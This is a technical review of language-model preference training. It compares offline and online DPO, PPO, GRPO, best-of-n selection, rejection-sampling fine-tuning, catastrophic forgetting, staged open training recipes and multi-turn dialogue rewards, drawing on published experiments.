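Later studies found that DPO performed worse than methods such as PPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* as one of these studies. The cited study worked on improving PPO's implementation, which may explain much of the difference, since PPO is hard to tune.

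*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across many preference datasets and tests. It also varied PPO's reward model and training prompts, neither of which has a counterpart in DPO. The results are useful for choosing a complete training setup but harder to interpret as a test of the loss, because PPO's loss, its separate reward model and its training on newly generated responses could each give it an advantage over DPO.

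### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh responses. They used the same IPO loss for offline and online training. Offline training used stored preference pairs from a dataset. In online training, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a preference model selected the better one. The preference model had been trained on the same stored pairs, so online training used no additional human judgements.

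The Google DeepMind researchers used four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues, Anthropic's harmless dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on each dataset and treated its labels as ground truth, using it to relabel the training pairs and evaluate the finished policies. The policies and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each.

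At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better policies than offline training, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but used one fixed configuration online.

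They then tested five possible explanations. One was that online training covers a greater variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on this stored set. The new policy did little better than the ordinary offline policies, except on Chatbot Arena. Training on the same pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so the order matters, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

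The researchers tested another possible explanation, that the stored responses were too poor. They generated new pairs with the finished online policies, which wrote much better responses, and relabelled them with the large preference model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Better responses were evidently not enough when they were very different from what the starting model would write.

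The third explanation was that the separate preference model is better than a policy at recognising good responses. A policy can also classify responses, by predicting that the one with the higher log-ratio will be preferred. The preference model was more accurate than the policies, but improving a policy's accuracy probably wouldn't help, because accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of the offline policies' writing.

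Offline policies classified the stored pairs correctly 60–70% of the time. Online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that an online policy never gets good at classifying a fixed set because, as soon as it starts to tell better responses from worse ones in a batch, it writes different responses.

Displacement helps explain why offline training improves the writing less. The winning responses in the dataset became less likely under every method, most of all offline. An offline policy can reduce the loss by making the winning response unlikely and the losing one even less likely, which may hardly affect what it normally writes. In online training, the current policy writes both responses in each pair, so changing their probabilities directly affects its output.

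The other two explanations concerned the loss function and the policy's size. When the researchers replaced IPO with instruction tuning on the better response of each pair, the gap mostly remained, but again not on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, policies trained on the shuffled online pairs matched the online policies, so variety matters more for some losses than for others. Increasing the policy's size to as many as 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

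Of the changes to the stored data, including responses close to what the starting model would write helped most. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairs with one response from an online policy after 800 steps and one after 4,000. Both kinds of pair contain a clear difference in quality, but the starting model wouldn't write either response in the second kind.

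This partly conflicts with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where pairs of responses that came from other models and differed widely in quality greatly improved DPO's results. Tang and colleagues used smaller models, an artificial judge, and IPO instead of DPO, so the two experiments don't show how a developer should balance contrast within pairs against closeness to the policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that some of the reasons given for PPO's advantage apply only to DPO, so offline methods that fix DPO's faults could still match PPO in some settings.

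### Online DPO

DPO can also use fresh responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure for online DPO:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Apply the DPO loss to these pairs.
5. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

This brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, but not PPO's value network. A language model can also judge the pairs. *AlphaDPO* (2024) notes that one such method accepts feedback from any language model, including one stronger than the policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that the online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm in which a policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model.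 A simple loss on pairs can therefore solve the same game when the pairs are generated during training.

Frequent judging takes a lot of resources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a method that requires less judging, in which one batch of responses is sampled from the policy before training and the resulting pairs are mixed with an existing dataset. The new pairs are on-policy at first but become outdated as the policy changes.

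Lanchantin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, measured how often the model that writes the responses needs updating. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 real chat prompts. A copy of the policy wrote the responses, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best and worst. The researchers varied the number of training steps between updates of the copy and compared the results with GRPO, using the same reward model. Language models judged the chat results, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

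| Training | Updates to the copy writing the responses | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The stored responses in the second row came from the starting model itself, so they were as close to it as possible. DPO still gained much more when the responses were updated as the policy changed. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' main result, here with a larger model and DPO itself.

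Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that DPO with occasional updates does about as well as fully online DPO. The AlpacaEval scores support this, but on Arena-Hard, updating every 10 steps was clearly worse than updating every step. Updating only every 100 steps made chat training unstable. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard.

The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and the policies' responses generally grew longer during online training. The researchers limited the effect by using a length-adjusted reward to choose the final version of each policy. But no people judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect biases shared by the reward model and the automated judges.

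In a separate experiment on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, the starting model solved 47.4% of the problems in the Math500 test. DPO on stored responses raised this to 53.7%, DPO with updates every 100 steps to 58.9%, online DPO to 58.7% and GRPO to 58.1%. Infrequent updates were therefore enough in this experiment, and they save time because many machines can write responses in parallel without waiting for each training step.

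In the mathematics runs with updates, the preferred responses did not become much less likely, so adding an instruction-tuning term like ORPO's to prevent displacement did not help. This suggests that displacement is partly a problem of stored data, although the rewards in this experiment were also more reliable than most preference labels.

The policy trained online only on chat scored well on chat, but its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts, with the reward model for chat and the checker for mathematics, gave 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. The combined run used many more chat prompts, so the higher Arena-Hard score may not come from adding mathematics.

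### Do the variants differ?

Researchers who introduce a new loss usually test it on their own choice of models and data. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented many algorithms in the same software and did about 240 training runs, all on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the main test used other problems from the same set.

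One experiment compared plain DPO with 19 other losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs per loss. None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. The results are too weak to support this. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, but this gap of about four points missed the corrected threshold. Because the experiment couldn't confirm a difference that large, it can't show that the losses are nearly equivalent. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants each ended with the same training loss in all five runs, because a software fault kept the data in the same order. This is hard to reconcile with the published accuracies, which vary between runs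 for every variant.

Li used each method's published default settings without tuning them, but SimPO's look unsuitable. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the preferred response would need an average log-probability 5 nats per token higher than the rejected one's to reach the margin, equivalent to making each token about 150 times as likely. The original *SimPO* paper found that a β of 10 worked better in some cases.

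The ranking also changed with model size. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released Qwen model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Instruction tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | Not run |

SimPO ranked last on the smaller model and first on the larger one. Li used full fine-tuning for the smaller model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the larger one. LoRA made little difference in a test at 3 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal.

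Answer format explains much of SimPO's lead over instruction tuning. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the required form. With a more flexible method of finding the answer, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters drops by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, while instruction tuning's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, so nearly all of the lead disappears. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of the problems by the flexible count but only 10.7% by the strict one.

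The study has a single author, covers one family of small models and uses only school mathematics for training. When Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on a harder mathematics benchmark, their scores differed by only 0.5 points. Their scores were equally close on three general reasoning benchmarks. None of these tests measures whether people like a response, so the results are weak evidence about which loss to use for a chat assistant.

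Li found GRPO 8.9 points ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but GRPO used fresh responses while DPO used stored ones. Lanchantin and colleagues also found GRPO ahead when DPO used stored responses, and the two performed similarly when DPO used fresh ones. The studies still conflict on online DPO, which uses fresh responses, because Li's version, one of 20 variants tested, scored 48.4%, slightly below plain DPO. Li did not test chat, where Lanchantin and colleagues saw their largest gains from fresh responses.

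## Instruction tuning and reward-model selection compared with reinforcement learning

Online DPO and GRPO score the policy's own responses and then train the policy to raise the scores. A developer with the same human judgements could use a simpler method, such as instruction-tuning the model on the responses people preferred and ignoring the rejected ones. Another option is to train a reward model but use it only to pick the best of several samples. The developer can then send that sample to the user or save it as an example for instruction tuning.

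Instruction tuning and reward-model selection are simpler than reinforcement learning, but they use less of the information in the preference judgements. Training a model to imitate the preferred responses doesn't teach it what was wrong with the others. Selection uses the reward model's ranking but not the gaps between its scores, so a narrow winner counts as much as a clear one. Reinforcement learning uses low scores as well as high ones, but needs more computation.

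### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Sparrow's reranking did this with eight candidates. This selection leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the distribution of responses the user sees still has a KL divergence from the model's own distribution.

To estimate it, rank all possible responses to a prompt by reward, and let u be the share of the model's probability that falls below a given response. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all rank lower. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response by n × u^(n−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

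KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The formula gives 1.20 nats at n = 8 and 3.17 at n = 64 for any prompt and reward model.

Researchers often treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Treating it as exact assumes that no single response has much probability. Suppose the model can give only two responses, each half the time. Best-of-8 then returns the better one unless all eight samples are the worse one, which happens once in 256 tries. The divergence is 0.67 nats, while the formula gives 1.20.

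Best-of-n can't move far from the original model because the bound on its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Ziegler and colleagues allowed one of their policies to diverge by 10 nats, and by the formula best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to diverge that much. According to the same paper, a variant that selects block by block as the model writes can reach similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with about a tenth of the samples.

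Soft best-of-n comes closer to what reinforcement learning aims for. It picks one of the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), where λ has the same role as β in the KL-penalised objective. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result approaches the best policy π* and that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, that divergence is at most

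ln(1 + (e^(1/λ) − 1)² / (4n × e^(1/λ)))

At λ = 1, eight samples bring the bound down to 0.03 nats. At λ = 0.1, where the reward counts for much more, the bound is 6.5 nats with eight samples, and getting it below 0.1 nats takes about 52,000 samples. These are worst cases, but they show why selection works well for mild improvements and needs far more samples for large ones.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

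A developer can also train the model on the selected responses so that users need only one sample. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model, or check them with a program if the task has a right answer.
3. Keep the best response to each prompt, or every response that passes the check.
4. Instruction-tune the model on the prompts and the responses it kept.
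5. Return to the first step with the new model, if another round seems worthwhile.

Meta used this method to train the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes several successive versions, each trained after Meta collected new preference data. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and after that it added PPO on top. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller models were trained on the responses selected from them. At first, each round used samples from only the previous version, and one version got worse at writing rhyming poems. The researchers then added the best samples from all earlier rounds.

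Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is close to REINFORCE. If a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no baseline, the policy gradient only makes the correct samples more probable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point out that this is the same as sampling from the model and instruction-tuning it on the correct answers. In practice, the two methods differ mainly in how often the model generates new samples, which happens at every step in reinforcement learning and perhaps once a round in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

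Training on the response that a learned reward model scores highest ignores how high that score is. If eight responses to a hard prompt score between 0.1 and 0.3, the model trains on the one at 0.3 just as it would on a response at 0.9. Requiring a minimum score would prevent this, but then the hardest prompts may contribute no examples. GRPO would also raise the probability of the response at 0.3, but it would lower the probability of those at 0.1.

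### Cost in training and in use

Instruction tuning on existing examples takes the least compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for instruction tuning and 60 for PPO. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. PPO used about twelve times as much compute as instruction tuning, but pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so even PPO added less than 2%. Paying people to write and rank responses was an extra cost.

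Best-of-n needs no policy training, but it requires extra responses for every request. In a small experiment in *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 12,000 general-knowledge questions for two passes, with five responses per question, so GRPO generated 120,000 responses. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning generated half as many. Best-of-64 would generate 63 extra responses per request and, leaving out the compute for training updates, would pass GRPO's total after about 1,900 requests, which a popular assistant would receive almost immediately.

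Selection is still useful when there are few requests, or when the reward keeps changing, because the developer can swap in a new reward model without retraining the policy. It also lets the developer check whether a reward model is useful before paying for training. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue test, DPO did about as well as best-of-128, which suggests that a single sample from a trained model can match the best of many samples chosen by selection.

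### Summaries and InstructGPT

The first strong evidence that preference training beats imitation came from summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), the follow-up to Ziegler and colleagues' work, started with a model instruction-tuned on Reddit posts and their authors' own summaries. The researchers sent raters batches of paired summaries from the current policy, the starting model, the Reddit authors and various baselines. They trained a reward model on the raters' choices, then trained the policy with PPO. Working in batches removed the half-hour deadline that had made quality checks difficult in the earlier project.

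*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with reinforcement learning to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. An instruction-tuned model about ten times the size won only 43% of the time. Imitation was at a disadvantage here because the examples were whatever Reddit users had happened to write, and a model that copied them perfectly would win at most half the time.

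InstructGPT is a fairer test, because OpenAI paid its contractors to write good examples. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example responses, reward-model training used about 33,000 prompts for which contractors ranked four to nine responses each, and PPO used about 31,000 prompts without labels. OpenAI trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors then compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data was excluded from training.

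Labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was also given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. Contractors who had produced none of the training data gave similar results.

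The 73% figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT learned from more human judgement than the imitation model did. It had the same example responses plus tens of thousands of rankings. OpenAI didn't test what would have happened if the contractors had spent the ranking time writing more examples. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the imitation model to keep, so the imitation model had already benefited somewhat from the reward model.

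They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Both models trained on about a million examples but did slightly worse than the one trained to imitate the contractors. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this to public datasets favouring tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

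PPO also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit the damage, the researchers added a third term to the objective:

average reward − β × KL + γ × average of ln π(pretraining text)

The new term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. It reduced the drop in performance on every test and raised one score above GPT-3's, without lowering people's preference for the model, but scores on translation and two reading tests didn't fully recover. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and still didn't return scores on the two reading tests checked to their old level.

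*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) later tested how well the methods handle unfamiliar inputs. On summarisation and instruction-following, RLHF generalised better than instruction tuning, and its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data. RLHF also made responses less varied, which *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites as a reason to reward novelty during training. A developer who wants many different drafts of a story may therefore prefer the instruction-tuned model, even if people like each draft a little less.

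### The case for a few good examples

InstructGPT got better results from its contractors' work on about 13,000 prompts than from a million public examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used even less data, fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to answer in.

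Human judges rated LIMA's responses at least as good as those of GPT-4 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. These results are impressive for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but they count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 was strictly better 57% of the time. The models also had different pretraining. A fair test of whether preference training adds anything would start from LIMA and train it further on comparisons.

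The InstructGPT results allow a rough version of that test because all the models started from GPT-3. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an 85% win rate over GPT-3 is a lead of about 1.7 points, and a 73% win rate over the instruction-tuned model is a lead of about 1.0. Instruction tuning would then account for 0.7 points of the improvement and the rest of the training for 1.0. This split is approximate because preferences don't have to fit a single scale, but instruction tuning does not appear to account for most of the improvement.

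Human-written examples may still account for most of a model's early improvement. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting them for Llama 2 at 27,540, because the model's own responses were by then often as good as the ones people wrote, and moved their annotation effort to comparisons. This fits LIMA's claim that a modest number of good examples is enough to teach the response format. But once a model writes as well as its annotators, imitating them can't improve it much further, while people can still judge which of two good answers is better.

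### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can cause catastrophic forgetting of others. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning on specialised tasks reduced general-ability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. Some requests, such as a mathematics problem that the model must answer in lowercase letters, need both specialised and general abilities.

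Several studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning does much less damage. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, along with mathematics and safety. The examples for instruction tuning came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In each cell of this table, the first number is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

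| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary chat, Llama started with a win rate of 41.6% against GPT-4. Its win rate was 0% after instruction tuning on the arithmetic puzzles and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

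Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and tried to explain it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time and in wording B 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If it learns only from its own correct samples, it moves towards 75% A and 25% B, a divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no always-correct policy can be closer. Imitating an outside teacher that always uses wording B leads to a divergence of 2.30 nats, and imitating one that uses a wording the model gives one time in a thousand leads to 6.9 nats.

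The researchers tested whether distance predicts forgetting using a small image classifier, which they could train to completion many times. Its task was to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the correct parity counted as a right answer. The KL divergence on the new task, this time averaged over the original model's outputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the network's weights accounted for at most 58%. With language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

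The researchers also used the classifier to test whether the algorithm matters. They found the set of correct labels closest to the original model's outputs and trained on those labels by imitation, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another comparison on chemistry questions, learning only from the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which also learns from wrong answers but used stored answers, caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning. These results suggest that where the responses come from matters more than whether the model learns from bad ones.

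Chen and colleagues found that how much a model forgets during rejection-sampling fine-tuning depends on how often it generates new samples. When it generated them at the start of every pass through the data, it did as well on the new task as with ordinary instruction tuning and forgot little or nothing. When training used a single set of samples from the starting model, forgetting was severe, as much as 34.6 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

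That second result fits poorly with the explanation in *RL's Razor*, because the single set contained the starting model's own correct responses, which should move the model the least. Chen and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general knowledge, imitating its own samples gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while imitating the larger model gave a divergence of 9.2 and a smaller loss of 11.9 points.

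Some of the forgetting may have come from overly aggressive instruction-tuning settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of these experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches, so that the model took more but smaller steps. On a tool-use task, one such setting reduced accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on the old ones. They also retested Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge. With gentler settings, instruction tuning matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

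Developers usually choose the settings that score highest on the new task, which hides the loss of old abilities. On chemistry questions, this gained 2.2 points on the new task but lost a further 7.1 on the old ones, compared with choosing by the sum of the two scores. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign in the training loss or the size of the weight changes, so a developer has to test the old abilities directly. Most of the loss was on tasks where the model writes code, mathematics or free text, while multiple-choice scores fell much less. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge, even though it has become worse at putting it into a usable answer.

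On-policy training kept its advantage on some tasks even with better settings. Joshi and colleagues mainly compared instruction tuning with self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that can also see the example response supplies next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. The model then trains to match those probabilities. The two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use, but on US bar exam questions, with forgetting limited to 3 points, instruction tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. Only one of their comparisons included GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried dozens of settings for each method and still found a gap, so I don't think the choice of settings explains all of it. But the size of the gap in the table above reflects the settings as much as the method.

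The choice of teacher model also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), examples from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own responses were presumably more like the teacher's. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the instruction-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason for the forgetting, based on a very simple linear model. Even when every example is correct, the model learns the examples' style, and this can shift its answers to earlier questions. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps ordinary instruction tuning but uses sampling to make the examples more like what the model would write itself.

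*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with instruction tuning on science questions, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Instruction tuning learned the new task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits that the model used for its earlier abilities.

Mixing in old data is a simpler remedy for forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a model with one old behaviour and one new one. A model that perfectly imitates examples of only the new behaviour loses the old one entirely, but if a fifth of the examples show the old behaviour, the model produces it a fifth of the time. InstructGPT's pretraining term and Meta's reuse of earlier samples both use this approach. Reinforcement learning can need old data too, because once the old behaviour becomes rare, a batch of samples may contain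 none of it.

Nearly all of these experiments rewarded answers that a program could check, so they provide limited evidence about preference training. PPO on preferences made InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension and translation, even with a KL penalty. Online training on chat alone also made Lanchantin and colleagues' model worse at mathematics, although every response was on-policy. Training a model on its own samples doesn't prevent these losses if the reward favours answers that suit chat but work poorly on other tasks.

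### What each stage adds in open recipes

Current developers rarely choose one of these methods. They run several in sequence, and a few publish the results after each stage. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024, had instruction tuning first, then DPO on preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and precise instructions that a program could check. These are some of the scores for the 8-billion-parameter version:

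| Test | Instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in chat, as expected from training on preferences, and also improved mathematics. The last stage added a few points on the kinds of task it trained on and little on others. Safety was best after instruction tuning and fell at both later stages, a decline that the chat score alone would not show.

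The table doesn't show how much each method would add on its own, because each stage starts from the previous one's result and uses different data. The last stage also had less room for improvement, and it trained on problems from the same sources as two of these tests, which favours it on those rows.

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) comes closer to separating the effects of imitation and comparison. For its reasoning model, the researchers paired strong responses from a large Qwen model with weak ones from a very small Qwen model. More instruction tuning on the strong responses made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. Apparently the model had learned all it could by imitating responses of that quality but could still learn from how they differed from weak ones. The final reinforcement learning also gave better results when it started from the DPO model rather than the instruction-tuned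 one.

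## Rewards for whole conversations

Most of the training methods described so far score one reply at a time, which can favour the wrong reply in a conversation. Suppose a user asks for an email telling the landlord to fix the heating. The model could write a complete, polite email, or it could ask how long the heating has been off and whether the user has complained before. A reward model might score the email 0.8 and the questions 0.3, because the email does what the user asked.

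Three turns later, the ranking has reversed. The user who got the draft has since mentioned two earlier complaints and a baby in the flat, and the model has added these details to an email with the wrong tone. The user who got the question gave the same details right away.

| First reply | Immediate score | Score of the email three turns later |
|---|---|---|
| Complete draft | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.9 |

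The question helps only if the user answers it. Suppose the user answers with probability p and otherwise gives up, an outcome worth 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds 0.6 only when p is above 0.625. A rater who sees only the two replies would have to guess how the user will react.

### Dialogue as a decision process

For conversations, researchers use a Markov decision process, in which each action affects the situation that follows. The state s is everything said up to the user's latest message, and the action y is the model's next reply. The user is part of the environment and writes the next message with probabilities that depend on the conversation so far. A reward R arrives after the last turn. The value of a reply is then

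Q(s, y) = average of R over the ways the conversation could continue after y

with the current policy writing the model's later replies. In the landlord example, the draft has a value of 0.6, and at p = 0.75 the question has a value of 0.7. A policy-gradient update can use these values in place of immediate scores.

The KL penalty also applies to whole conversations. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the model's replies and the user's messages. When two policies talk to the same user, the probabilities of the user's messages cancel in the ratio of the conversation's probabilities under the two policies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) proves that the KL divergence for a whole conversation is the sum of the average divergences at each turn.

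The hard part is credit assignment. A single score at the end doesn't show which of the model's five replies earned it.

### Early chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) started with a chatbot trained on film subtitles. Such chatbots often answered "I don't know" or got stuck in loops, and two copies could exchange "See you later" indefinitely. The researchers wrote a three-part reward that favoured replies that were unlikely to draw one of eight dull responses, differed from the speaker's previous turn and fitted the conversation. Two copies of the chatbot then talked for up to five turns, and the researchers trained the chatbot by crediting these replies with the conversation's total reward.

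Human judges compared the chatbot before and after this training. On single replies, they preferred the new version 40% of the time and the old one 36%. On five-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 12%, so a large improvement in the conversation hardly showed in its individual replies. But the judges only read conversations between two chatbots and didn't talk to either one.

The trained chatbots still got into longer loops, asking each other's name and age over and over. The repetition penalty missed these loops because it compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. Li and colleagues concluded that a handwritten reward couldn't cover everything that makes a conversation good and that rewards should ideally come from people.

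Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for such rewards in the way people chatted. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. From the text they computed how positive the user's messages were, how much the user typed, how long the conversation lasted and how often the user laughed, measured by counting "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and for staying close to the user's meaning.

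Without a KL penalty, the policy asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, its replies became polite and cheerful, and its total rating on five seven-point scales rose from about 12 to between 14 and 15. It also drew more of the rewarded reactions, which were supposed to measure quality, than the chatbot it started from, but people didn't rate its conversations any better.

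### Comparing finished conversations

Shani and colleagues replace these signals with preferences between complete conversations. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), extends Nash learning from human feedback:

1. The policy holds two complete conversations on the same topic.
2. A preference model reads both and gives the probability that the first is better.
3. A value network predicts this result from the unfinished conversation, minus the KL penalties still to come.
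4. Training updates the policy using each reply's advantage over that prediction.
5. The updated policy holds the next pair of conversations.

A rater can compare two whole conversations that differ from the first reply onwards. If the rater compared only replies at the same point in a conversation, training might teach the policy how best to recover from a bad opening. Comparing whole conversations also teaches it to avoid that opening.

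The researchers tested MTPO on conversations between a teacher and a student, both played by small T5 language models. The teacher wasn't told each student's preferred way of learning, such as class discussion. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, labelled the preferences between conversations and judged the results.

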